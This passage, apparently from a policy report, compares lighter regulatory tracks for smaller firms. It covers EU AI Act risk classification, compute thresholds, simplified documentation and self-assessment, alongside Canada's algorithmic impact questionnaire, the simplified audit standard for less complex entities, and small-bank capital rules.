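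The evidence on timing is stronger than the evidence on cause. A category based on past size will be out of date for a fast-growing firm. The EU's legal definition of an SME has a comparable delay, because a firm that grows past the limits normally keeps its status until it has exceeded them for two consecutive accounting periods. An AI product's user base can multiply many times over in two years.

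### Firms that stay below the line

Some firms deliberately stay under a threshold. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied US companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million, which did not need an outside audit of their internal controls. Compared with control firms, companies with a reason to stay small invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, published more bad news and reported lower earnings. All of these would tend to keep the float down.

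In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) looked for the same behaviour around several thresholds. They found significant bunching, with unusually many companies just below the thresholds. From the extent of the bunching, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median US public company 4.1% of its market value.

Many of these companies may simply have judged the audit too expensive, but a company that knows its controls are weak has an extra reason to avoid it. If such companies gather below the threshold, the share of unsafe cases there will be higher than a regulator would guess from small companies in general. The lighter track depends on that share being low. A regulator could check by inspecting a random sample of companies just under the threshold.

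### The use the firm declares

A system's use is a better guide to harm than its developer's size, because it shows what is at stake for the people affected. A system that ranks job applicants can keep someone from getting a job whether 40 people built it or 4,000. The AI Act classifies systems mainly by use, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

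The provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, states the intended use. Authorities look for it in the instructions, the advertising and the technical documentation. If a provider's marketing promotes high-risk uses, excluding them in the terms of service doesn't take the system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission also considers a product intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for nearly everything, without consistent limits.

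These rules make it harder to misdescribe a product, but a customer can still use it in a way the provider didn't intend. Suppose an employer buys a general document-sorting tool and sets it to rank job applicants. Because the employer has changed the tool's intended purpose, it legally becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original developer must normally help by providing documentation and technical access. But under the 2026 amendment, it doesn't have to provide either if it clearly specified that its tool must not be turned into a high-risk system. The employer would then have to assess a system it did not build and may know little about.

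### Leaving the high-risk list under Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system that Annex III would make high-risk if the system does only minor work, such as removing duplicate applications. The exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour. This condition alone rules out most CV-ranking software. It can also rule out systems that evaluate someone other than the applicant. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics as it does so.

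A system that does no profiling must then meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for. Scoring or ranking them would go too far.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in it, without materially changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
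- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions, but does not evaluate or recommend anything in the individual case.

The conditions all describe systems that should have no material influence on the decision. Under the draft guidelines, a system that meets one of them qualifies for the lighter track without a separate test of whether it poses a significant risk, even though "certain risks might remain". The conditions therefore serve as a proxy for risk. They probably work well for a tool that converts CVs into a common format. They would work less well if the tool garbled foreign qualifications and recruiters never looked at the originals, because errors in a narrow task can still spoil the decisions that depend on it.

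To limit misuse, the European Commission tells providers to read the conditions narrowly and treats connected systems as one. A firm that splits its ranking software into five modules, each with a minor task, still has a high-risk system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system either. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory, or limited to improving finished work.

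Before selling the system, the provider has to write down its assessment. Under the draft guidelines, this should include the system's intended purpose, the reason it falls under Annex III, the condition that applies and why, and the reason it does not count as profiling. It need not include test results or the number of people affected. The provider then registers the system in an EU database. None of the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply after that, so wrongly exempting a system loses far more assurance than wrongly placing it in the lighter of two tracks that both involve testing.

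The 2026 amendment kept this procedure but shortened the database entry. The earlier list of required information, copied in Statewatch's *Annex II*, included a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the member states where the provider sells the system. Legislators deleted both items. The current list, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, still requires the provider's name and contact details, the system's name, purpose and market status, and the condition the provider relies on. The provider must also keep the full assessment and give it to national authorities on request.

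According to the amendment's preamble, the shorter entry reduces costs "without undermining the protection" that the Act provides. An authority that asks for the file can still examine a classification, order the provider to comply and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. But it has less information when deciding whose file to request. It can see that a firm claims its system performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why the firm claims this or whether it sells the system in the authority's country. Employers and rejected applicants can't demand the file under this provision, so they have lost the only explanation they would have seen. The firm saves perhaps an hour of work, because it must still record its reasons internally.

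### Whether people classify systems consistently

Sorting by use works only if different people would put the same system in the same category. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in industry, published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, which classified 106 AI systems used in companies. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but the classification of the other 40% was unclear. Employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety were among the areas that caused the most doubt.

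Firms may also classify their systems differently than legislators expect. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups, in which appliedAI also took part, 33% expected their systems to be high-risk, while the Commission had assumed 5% to 15% for the market as a whole. Start-ups that answer a survey about regulation may be more exposed to it than most, so the gap does not prove that either figure was wrong. For *Quantitative Study about the Estimated Impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) had experts in law and computer science review a list of German AI products and projects. They too found that it was often unclear whether a provision applied, and estimated that about 30% of the systems would face any regulation under the Act.

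All three used early drafts of the law, and the Commission has since written well over a hundred pages of guidance with worked examples. The figures also measure doubt and totals, not how often independent classifiers disagree. An authority could measure that by giving the same 100 product descriptions to several providers and several inspectors and comparing their answers. It should count errors in each direction separately, because a firm that wrongly puts itself on the full track wastes money, while one that wrongly exempts itself adds a risky system to a group that nobody tests. Firms have an incentive to make the second mistake more often.

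### Canada's questionnaire

A questionnaire can combine many signs of risk in one score. Canadian federal departments must complete one, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use a system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. The current version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The risk questions cover topics such as the kind of decision, the data, and how long-lasting and reversible the effects would be. The answers earn points, and the total, as a share of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system gets. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets requirements for each level.

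| Level | Score | Expected effects | Peer review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | The system may make it |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one review | The system may make it |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | At least one review | A person must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent and irreversible | At least two reviews | A person must make it |

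Unlike a size threshold, this design ties the depth of checking to the expected effects on people. The scoring is more questionable, because departments fill in the form themselves and can lower their risk score by describing their own safeguards. A department that gets at least 80% of the available mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. For a system that scores 55%, the deduction would lower the score to about 47% and move the system from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision.

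Adding up points can also give a moderate total to a system that could do one very serious kind of harm but scores low on everything else. Toh and Jain (2026) avoid this in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal for deciding who should have access to which AI systems. They rate a system on capability, autonomy, the consequences in its field, and its use and safety record, and assign it the highest tier that any of these indicates. A harmless declared purpose cannot lower the tier. The drawback is that more systems end up in the upper tiers, including some that a weighted total would rightly have placed lower.

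Evidence from departments suggests that failing to complete the questionnaire is at least as big a problem as scoring it wrongly. The Tracking Automated Government register, which Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University launched in 2024, listed 303 automated tools in Canadian federal agencies. By then, the government had published about twenty completed assessments. The gap overstates non-compliance, because the directive doesn't cover older systems or tools that play no part in administrative decisions. But each department decides for itself whether its tool is covered. *The Globe and Mail* reported in February 2021 that the Department of National Defence had used AI services in a recruitment campaign without completing the questionnaire.

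Publication at least lets outsiders dispute a score. The immigration department published its assessment of a tool that sorts visitor visa applications and approves the eligibility part of straightforward ones. It rated the tool Level II, meaning moderate impact. A critic who thinks a slower or stricter review does more harm than that can look up the answers behind the rating. By contrast, the EU's shortened database entry shows a critic of an Article 6(3) exemption only which condition the provider chose.

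### Training compute

Declared use helps little in classifying general-purpose models because the same model can write poems and find security flaws. The AI Act therefore relies on its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute, although a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

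The link between compute and capability weakens as training methods improve. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same approximation, training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold, yet the model competed with the best of its time. Toh and Jain conclude that high compute can put a model in a higher tier, but low compute should not keep it out.

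Distillation widens the gap. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions, giving the student abilities that would have taken far more computation to develop without a teacher. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its larger reasoning model. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when the developers trained the same small model by large-scale trial and error without a teacher.

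The Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds very little. If a teacher model the size of DeepSeek-V3 generated 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, it would use about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or 0.003% of the threshold. The preamble doesn't mention the far larger amount of computation used to train the teacher, which a developer who distils someone else's model may not know.

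Developers can also shift computation from training to when someone uses the model. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses roughly a hundred times as much computation as one that writes 1,000, and none of the difference counts as training. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, compared using a fixed amount of computation for more training with using it when the model answers. On problems that a small model could already sometimes solve, extra computation at use let it beat a model 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, more training usually worked better. Developers can therefore stay under the threshold this way only to a limited extent, but a model's capability now depends partly on how much its user is willing to pay per question.

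The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so popularity can count towards designation even if the developer is small. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

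The Commission can also change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The amended Act gives the Parliament and the Council three months to object to each one, so this route suits gradual improvements in training better than a single surprising model. Designation is more flexible but requires someone to notice the model first. Toh and Jain would decide which models belong in their top tier mainly by evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. That would sort models more accurately, but it requires doing part of the full assessment to find out which models need it.

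Even a good threshold works only if developers report their compute honestly. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations or learning that it will, and outsiders can usually only estimate the total. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute figures.

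## Simplified documents and rules for smaller firms

The mildest relief an authority can offer a firm on a lighter track is to keep every requirement but shorten the paperwork. The AI Act does this for smaller firms. Audit standard-setters have gone further and written a separate, shorter rulebook for simple companies. Bank supervisors let small banks use cruder rules if they hold more capital or stick to a narrower business.

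### Three forms of relief in the AI Act

The amended Act simplifies the technical documentation and the quality management system for smaller providers. The technical documentation is the file that shows a system complies, and the quality management system is the set of procedures a firm uses to design, test and monitor its products.

| Provision | Who can use it | What becomes simpler | What has to stay |
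|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1) | SMEs and small mid-caps | The form of the technical documentation | Every element listed in Annex IV |
| Article 17(2) | All providers, especially SMEs and small mid-caps | How the firm runs its quality management system | The necessary rigour and level of protection |
| Article 63(1) | SMEs without partner or linked enterprises | Certain elements of the quality management system | The level of protection and the requirements for the AI system |

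Under Article 11, a firm that wants to simplify its documentation must use a form that the European Commission is to design. Notified bodies must accept the form, but they can ask for more evidence afterwards. No notified body reviews CV-screening software, so nobody asks for more evidence unless an authority later checks the documentation. The form therefore has to contain enough evidence by itself.

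Article 17(2) lets a provider scale its quality management to its size as long as it keeps "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required". Some procedures are unnecessary in a small firm. A company with 4,000 employees needs a formal way to tell testers in another country that the training data has changed, but in a company with 40, where the data team and the testers may sit in the same room, a shared list of changes can be enough. The small firm still needs somebody other than the developer to check the bias test, which is harder to arrange if it has only three engineers. If authorities apply the wording on rigour strictly, Article 17(2) does not relieve the firm of that burden.

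Article 63 used to cover only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff. The European Parliament and Council extended it to all SMEs without partner or linked enterprises, which are, broadly, firms connected to the SME by an ownership stake of at least 25%. This condition stops a large group from using the relief through a small subsidiary. The article does not cover small mid-caps. It also does not specify which "certain elements" an SME may simplify, which the European Commission is to do in guidelines.

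The Commission does not appear to have published the guidelines or the documentation form by early December 2026. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026), a notice on a Commission website, announced that guidance on a broad range of practical issues would follow during the year. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the planned documents, including guidelines on simplified quality management for SMEs and small mid-caps, although the final Article 63 does not cover small mid-caps.

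The Act has provided for a simplified documentation form for SMEs since 2024. The 2026 amendment sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring plans, but none for the form. A firm can simplify its documentation only by using the form, so the relief has no effect until the form exists. If it is not ready when the rules for CV screening start in December 2027, the 40-person firm will have to write the same kind of file as its large competitor.

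Small firms have more help with quality management. The standards body BSI describes EN 18286, the European quality management standard published in July 2026, as a practical basis for defining responsibilities and documenting processes. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives non-binding recommendations until the standards are in place. Neither document can determine what an SME may simplify, because Article 63 leaves that to the Commission.

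The Commission has made more progress on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, a different document that some users of high-risk systems must prepare. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027 and says that volunteers will try the draft on one of their own systems. A similar trial would suit the documentation form, but some volunteers should also write the full file so that the Commission could give the two versions to different inspectors and see whether both groups find the same faults.

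### What a shorter test record can leave out

The documentation listed in Annex IV includes a record of testing, which covers the procedures, test data, logs and signed reports. Suppose the small CV firm has scored 3,000 pairs of CVs, each pair identical except for the applicant's sex. Its full record is 60 pages long and contains an introduction to discrimination law, an explanation of the method, charts, a table of all 3,000 pairs and a signed report.

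The firm could fit most of the useful information into half a page: the software version, the date, the source of the CVs, the size of the score difference that counts as a failure, and the numbers of pairs and failures, with a breakdown by type of applicant. The form can omit the introduction, the standard explanations and the charts that repeat the table without loss. It can also omit the table itself if the firm keeps it and an inspector can get it.

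Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. If the simplified form replaces the detailed logs as the official documentation, a firm might conclude that it can delete the logs. The form should therefore require the firm to keep them and state where they are.

Some details take up almost no space, but the record is close to worthless without them. One is the number of trials. By the sample-size formula, "no failures" in 3,000 independent pairs supports a failure rate below 0.1%, but in 30 pairs it supports only a rate below 9.5%. Another is how the failures are distributed across groups. Twelve failures in 3,000 pairs is a rate of only 0.4%, but if all twelve occurred among the 60 pairs in which the applicant had taken parental leave, the software fails for one in five of those applicants.

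The firm must also record how many tests it ran. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a test of 100 pairs without a failure. If the firm runs five such tests on fresh CVs, it has a 90% chance of getting at least one clean result, which it could then report alone. Annex IV guards against this by requiring all test reports. If a simplified form required only "the test result", it would still cover the element but would remove that protection.

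A well-designed form could give more assurance than a long file. In a 60-page record, the number of trials can be hard to find or missing. A form with a box for that number makes an omission obvious and lets an inspector compare fifty firms in an afternoon. But the form only reduces the writing. The firm still has to run the 3,000 pairs, so it will save little if testing is its main expense.

### A shorter rulebook for simple audits

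The claim of equal assurance is clearer in company auditing. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free from errors or fraud large enough to mislead a reader. Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. In December 2023 the board issued a separate standard for "less complex entities", the ISA for LCE, for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2025. On its web page, *ISA for LCE*, the board says that an audit under this standard gives "the same level of assurance" as one under the full standards. Both give reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute.

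A company must pass several tests to qualify. IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) excludes listed companies and those with public interest characteristics, such as banks that take deposits, but a country may admit certain simple banks. The company's business, ownership, IT and accounting must also be simple. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2023), a staff paper on the reasons for the standard, gives the example of a straightforward organisation whose key management team has about five people or fewer. The board also expects each country to set a size limit as an extra safeguard, although it accepts that size and complexity are not the same thing.

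The board wrote the standard by going through every requirement in the ISAs and deciding whether to include, adapt or exclude it. Many of the exclusions don't reduce assurance. For example, the standard has no rules on supervising other auditors who examine parts of a group, because an auditor who needs such help generally can't use the standard. The exception is when the help is for a task that requires someone on the spot, such as counting stock in a distant warehouse.

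Other changes keep a check but make it shallower. The consultation draft required auditors to evaluate how a company assesses its own risks and monitors its internal controls. The final version requires them only to ask management about both, because the IAASB thought that inquiry would achieve the relevant outcome in a simple company. Inquiry also replaced an explicit preliminary assessment of whether the company can stay in business. In the terms of NIST's assessment guide, these changes replace an examination with an interview. That is reasonable if the owner can briefly explain the whole business, but less so if the owner is committing fraud.

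The board refused some requests for further cuts. Auditors must still presume that a company may have manipulated its revenue figures, and separately assess how prone the accounts are to error and how likely the company's own controls are to miss an error.

### Why fewer rules might still give reasonable assurance

The IAASB argues that assurance comes from the evidence an auditor gathers, and that the length of the rulebook doesn't determine it. Under either standard, the auditor must collect enough evidence to bring the risk of a wrong opinion down to an acceptably low level. A standard formula in auditing shows how this works:

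audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance of a serious error before any checks, control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. For a complex company with an inherent risk of 100% and a control risk of 50%, detection risk can be at most 10%. For a simple company with an inherent risk of 40% and the same control risk, detection risk can be as high as 25%. As in the calculation with Bayes' rule, a weaker check can give the same assurance when the risk is lower to begin with.

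The figures are invented, and the control risk is questionable. A small management team helps a company qualify for the shorter standard, but it can also make fraud easier. In a company with five managers, for example, one person may approve invoices, pay them and record them. If the controls would miss every serious error, control risk rises to 100%, and the auditor of the simple company can accept a detection risk of only 12.5%, which is nearly as strict as the limit for the complex company.

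The IAASB says the standard does not necessarily mean less work, and that auditors should not generally expect to save time. Its main advantages are that it is shorter and clearer, so auditors spend less effort reading rules that don't apply to their client. The small expected saving makes the claim of equal assurance more believable, but it also makes the standard less useful to anyone who wants a cheaper audit. Many commenters on the draft complained that it was too close to the full standards to offer much benefit.

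### Why auditors cannot add parts of the full standards

The standard is self-contained, so an auditor who meets a situation it was not designed for can't use the relevant ISA to fill the gap. Some respondents suggested add-on modules for single difficult topics. The IAASB rejected them, arguing that one closed set of rules is easier to understand, makes clear which rules the auditor followed, and leads to more consistent use. The board also left out a sentence saying that auditors may consult the ISAs for guidance, partly because it might imply that the ISAs were superior.

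A closed rulebook helps readers of audit reports. If auditors could mix rules, two reports could name the same standard even though one auditor had added six procedures and the other none. However, under a closed rulebook, one unexpected complication can force the whole audit onto the other track.

### Two classes of audit

The board received 145 comment letters on the draft. Some respondents opposed a separate standard because it could create "two-tiers" of audits and lead people to regard audits under the shorter standard as lower quality. Two international bodies of regulators, one for audit and one for securities markets, warned that it could confuse people about how much assurance they were getting. One regulator and several national standard-setters doubted that the draft achieved reasonable assurance, because it omitted some ISA requirements and much of the guidance on applying them.

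In reply, the IAASB pointed out that countries were already developing their own standards for simple companies, and that differing national rules would not serve the public. It also planned to explain the standard better. It responded to the doubts about assurance by defining more precisely which companies may use the standard and adjusting the requirements to fit them. In September 2023, 17 of the 18 board members voted for the final text and one abstained.

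The point about national standards supports having one international standard instead of many, but it does not show that the shorter audit catches as many errors. The narrower definition is a better answer, because the claim depends on keeping complex companies out. Even so, the board relied on its members' judgement and the consultation. The staff paper describes no trial in which auditors applied both standards to the same accounts.

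The board made the difference between the tracks visible by having the audit report name the shorter standard. Some respondents asked why this was necessary if the assurance is the same. The board kept the reference for transparency, so that a bank considering a loan can see which standard the auditor used. The AI Act's declaration of conformity has no such reference.

### Companies that outgrow the standard

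A company can also become too complex for the simplified standard during an audit. If a family bakery starts selling franchises and lending money to the buyers, its auditor may have to agree new terms with the client, review the planning, consider extra work on the opening balances and add every procedure the ISAs require. One of the two regulators' bodies warned that switching midway could take longer than using the ISAs from the start. It also doubted whether auditors who didn't know the ISAs would recognise a complex situation.

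The IAASB made a switch less likely. Respondents had said the usual trigger would be a single difficult accounting estimate, such as the value of an unusual asset. The final standard therefore allows an isolated complex estimate if the company as a whole is still simple, and it includes stronger requirements for auditing such estimates. The board also promised a guide to switching. These changes address the cost of switching better than they address the regulators' other concern, because an auditor who fails to notice the complexity will not know to use the guide.

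When a company moves to the full standards in a later year, the new audit report need not mention that the auditor used a different standard for the previous year's figures. The IAASB says the auditor may add a note about this, but without one, a reader comparing the two years may not know that the audits followed different standards.

AI products can stop fitting a category even faster. A firm might complete a simplified form for a program that looks for keywords in CVs, then replace the program with a language model in an update. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but a firm whose size has not changed can use the simplified form again. If a company changed this much, its auditor would have to reconsider whether the shorter standard still fitted.

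### Adoption and the lack of results

The board can't put its standard into use by itself. National law may prescribe other standards, an audit firm may have no procedures for using the new one, and the client may turn out to be too complex for it. Adoption therefore differs between countries and firms.

It is also too early to know how well the standard works. For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, it first applies to the 2026 accounts, and auditors will normally sign those reports in 2027. Auditors could start using it earlier, but there seems to be no published comparison of how many serious errors they miss under each standard. A regulator could produce one by having a second team re-audit a random sample of companies from both tracks. Complaints and corrected accounts would be weaker evidence, because lenders and journalists pay less attention to small companies than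 to listed ones.

The two sets of rules will also diverge. The IAASB promised users of the shorter standard at least three years of stability, so no revision can take effect before 15 December 2028. It plans to begin each update only after revising the corresponding ISA. Revised ISAs on fraud and on whether a company can stay in business apply to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so auditors on the full track will follow newer rules on both subjects for two years or more. When the board updates the shorter standard, it will consider whether each change is relevant and proportionate for a simple company, so it may not adopt all of them.

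That delay gives small audit firms time to learn the rules, and it may do little harm if the revisions mostly concern complex companies. The same delay would be more serious for AI, because a simplified form left unchanged from 2027 to 2030 could easily miss kinds of failure that inspectors had learned to look for in the meantime.

### Simpler bank rules with a wider margin

Bank supervisors require banks to have capital, which is roughly the money a bank's owners would lose before its depositors lose anything. A large bank has to analyse the risk of its loans and investments to work out how much capital it needs. A small bank can often skip part of that analysis if it accepts a stricter limit.

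A bank that estimates its losses crudely can be as safe as one that estimates them carefully if it holds enough extra capital. Suppose a bank expects to lose 2% of its assets in a severe recession. The error in that estimate has a standard deviation of one percentage point after careful analysis and three points after a crude method. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the bank needs capital equal to 4.3% of its assets after careful analysis, or 9.0% after the crude method, to keep the chance of running out at 1%.

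The United States has a scheme of this kind, the community bank leverage ratio, for banks with less than $10 billion in assets and only limited trading and off-balance-sheet business. The capital of a bank that joins must exceed a fixed share of its total assets, but the bank does not have to calculate risk-weighted capital ratios, which require more capital for riskier assets. Regulators set the share at 9% when the scheme began in 2020 and proposed in November 2025 to lower it to 8%. A bank outside the scheme must have at least 5% on the same measure to count as well capitalised, but must also meet the risk-weighted ratios.

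The extra safety from the 9% ratio depends on what the bank owns. If a bank with $1 billion in assets holds only ordinary home loans, with a risk weight of 50%, the usual rules require $50 million of the highest-quality capital and the 9% ratio requires $90 million. If it holds only risky construction loans, with a risk weight of 150%, the usual rules require $120 million, which is $30 million more than the 9% ratio. The 9% ratio is therefore least safe for the banks that gain the most from it. Regulators can refuse to let a bank use the ratio because of its risks, but then someone has to assess those risks.

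The Basel standardised approach, part of the international rules on bank capital, uses risk weights fixed in advance. A bank that lends €100 million to companies without a credit rating typically applies a weight of 100% and needs at least €8 million in capital. A bank with its own approved model might calculate a weight of 50% and need only €4 million. The Basel Committee, which writes these rules, limited such reductions in 2017. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank's total under its own models can't fall below 72.5% of the standardised figure, which would mean €5.8 million if these loans were its only business.

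The committee had reason to distrust the models. In a 2013 exercise, 32 international banking groups assessed many of the same borrowers, and their risk estimates differed enough to move a typical 10% capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England found in 2012 that a simple leverage ratio had been better than risk-weighted ratios at distinguishing the large banks that failed in the financial crisis from those that survived. More analysis does not always make an estimate more accurate, especially when the firm doing the analysis benefits from a low estimate of risk.

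The United Kingdom relies more on limiting the business that eligible banks can do. Its regime for small domestic deposit takers is open to banks with up to £20 billion in assets that lend mainly in the UK, do little trading and do not use their own models to set their capital. A bank in the regime that gets at least half of its funding from retail deposits does not have to calculate the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's long-term funding with its long-term assets. Ordinary savers tend to leave their money where it is, so the deposit condition provides much of the assurance that the calculation would.

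### Operating limits as a margin for AI

An AI system can have a safety margin too. Suppose the CV-screening software scores applicants from 0 to 100, and an employer wants to reject everyone who deserves less than 50. A thorough study, with panels of recruiters for every kind of job, shows that at least 99% of scores are within 5 points of the right one. The software can then automatically reject applicants who score below 45 and leave those between 45 and 50 to a recruiter. If a cheaper study can show only that 99% of scores are within 20 points, the software should automatically reject only applicants who score below 30. In both cases, it wrongly rejects at most 1% of applicants.

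With the cheaper study's wider margin, recruiters have to read more CVs. If 2% of applicants fall on each point of the scale in this range, they read an extra 30% of all CVs. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours a year for a product that screens 10,000 applicants annually, and 10,000 hours for one that screens a million. A thorough study costs about the same for either product, so the small firm may be better off with the wider margin and the large firm with the better study. Similarly, a small bank may prefer to hold extra capital instead of paying for a team of analysts. This reasoning is a better justification for treating small firms differently than the claim that their products are safer.

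A restriction on an AI system has to match the harm it is meant to prevent, whereas bank capital can absorb losses from almost any cause, including bad loans, fraud and lawsuits. A wider margin for automatic rejection does not help if the software scores older applicants 30 points too low, so the cheaper study would still have to check the 20-point limit for each group. Requiring the firm to hold insurance would be closer to requiring bank capital, but insurance would compensate rejected applicants afterwards without getting them the job.

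Limits are most useful when they are easier to check than the behaviour they restrict. An assessor can't test everything an AI purchasing agent might do, but can much more easily verify that the payment system refuses any order above €500. Instructions telling customers not to let the agent place large orders would be a much weaker limit, because every customer would have to read and follow them.

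The simplified form in Article 11 does not require a firm to restrict its product in return. The rules on testing in real-world conditions come closer to such an exchange. Under Article 60, a provider may test a high-risk system on real people before completing the conformity assessment. It needs an authority's approval for the test plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. It must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and the trial may normally last up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this option from Annex III uses to AI in many regulated products. The provider must still complete the ordinary assessment before selling the system, even if it is willing to keep the same limits permanently.

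## Self-assessment in place of an independent check

Self-assessment removes the outside examiner but can leave the requirements, documents and tests unchanged. A firm may write the full documentation and be the only one who ever reads it. The firm saves the examiner's fee and the wait for an appointment. How much the public loses depends on how many faults the firm misses that an examiner would have found, and on how often the firm finds a fault and passes the system anyway.

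### The two routes in Article 43

Article 43 of the AI Act sets out who carries out the conformity assessment. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider uses internal control, which Annex VI describes in four short points. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law.

The eighth area is biometrics, which covers identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits and recognising their emotions. A provider may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute, common specifications. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied only part of a standard, a notified body must assess the system under Annex VII. Unless the missing standards or the common specifications arrive before the rules start in December 2027, every provider of such a system will need a notified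 body. If they arrived a year later, the same face recognition system could then qualify for self-assessment, although its risks would not have changed.

Under Annex VII, the provider applies to one notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another, so it can't try several and use whichever approves the system. The body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and gets access to the data used for training and testing. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for an Annex III system. A provider that assesses itself has no certificate to renew. The notified body also audits the provider periodically and assesses any change that could affect compliance.

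Both routes end in the same declaration of conformity and the same CE mark, the symbol that shows a product meets EU requirements. The one visible difference is that if a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark and its name appears in the declaration. This helps a buyer of biometric software who knows what the number means, but not an employer choosing between CV-screening products, since none of them is likely to have the number.

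The Commission can extend Annex VII to the other seven areas through a delegated act. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so it needs evidence on how well self-assessment works.

### What the firm knows and what it wants to find

An unsafe system can pass a self-assessment because the firm fails to find a fault, or because it finds the fault and persuades itself that it doesn't matter. Suppose a firm's engineers would find 80% of serious faults but explain away a quarter of those, perhaps because a launch date is close. The firm would let through 40% of serious faults, half of them missed and half explained away. An outside examiner who knows the system less well might find only 65% of the faults, but if the examiner reports all of them, only 35% get through, and the outside check is better. If the firm explained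 away only a tenth of the faults it found, it would let through 28%, and the self-assessment would be better.

In practice, a notified body examines a system after the provider has already checked it. If the two missed faults independently, only 14% of unsafe systems would pass both checks. The real figure would probably be higher, because assessors tend to miss the same faults. Expecting an outside examination can also lead a provider to improve a system beforehand, because engineers who know the examiner will ask for the bias test have a good reason to run it.

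Examiners' inexperience with AI is a serious reason to let developers assess their own systems, but it is a weaker reason for CV screening than for the most advanced models. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate, and the final preamble limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". An examiner who has never tested a language model may find nothing that its developers missed. With CV-screening software, however, an outside statistician can run 3,000 pairs of CVs through it without knowing how it works.

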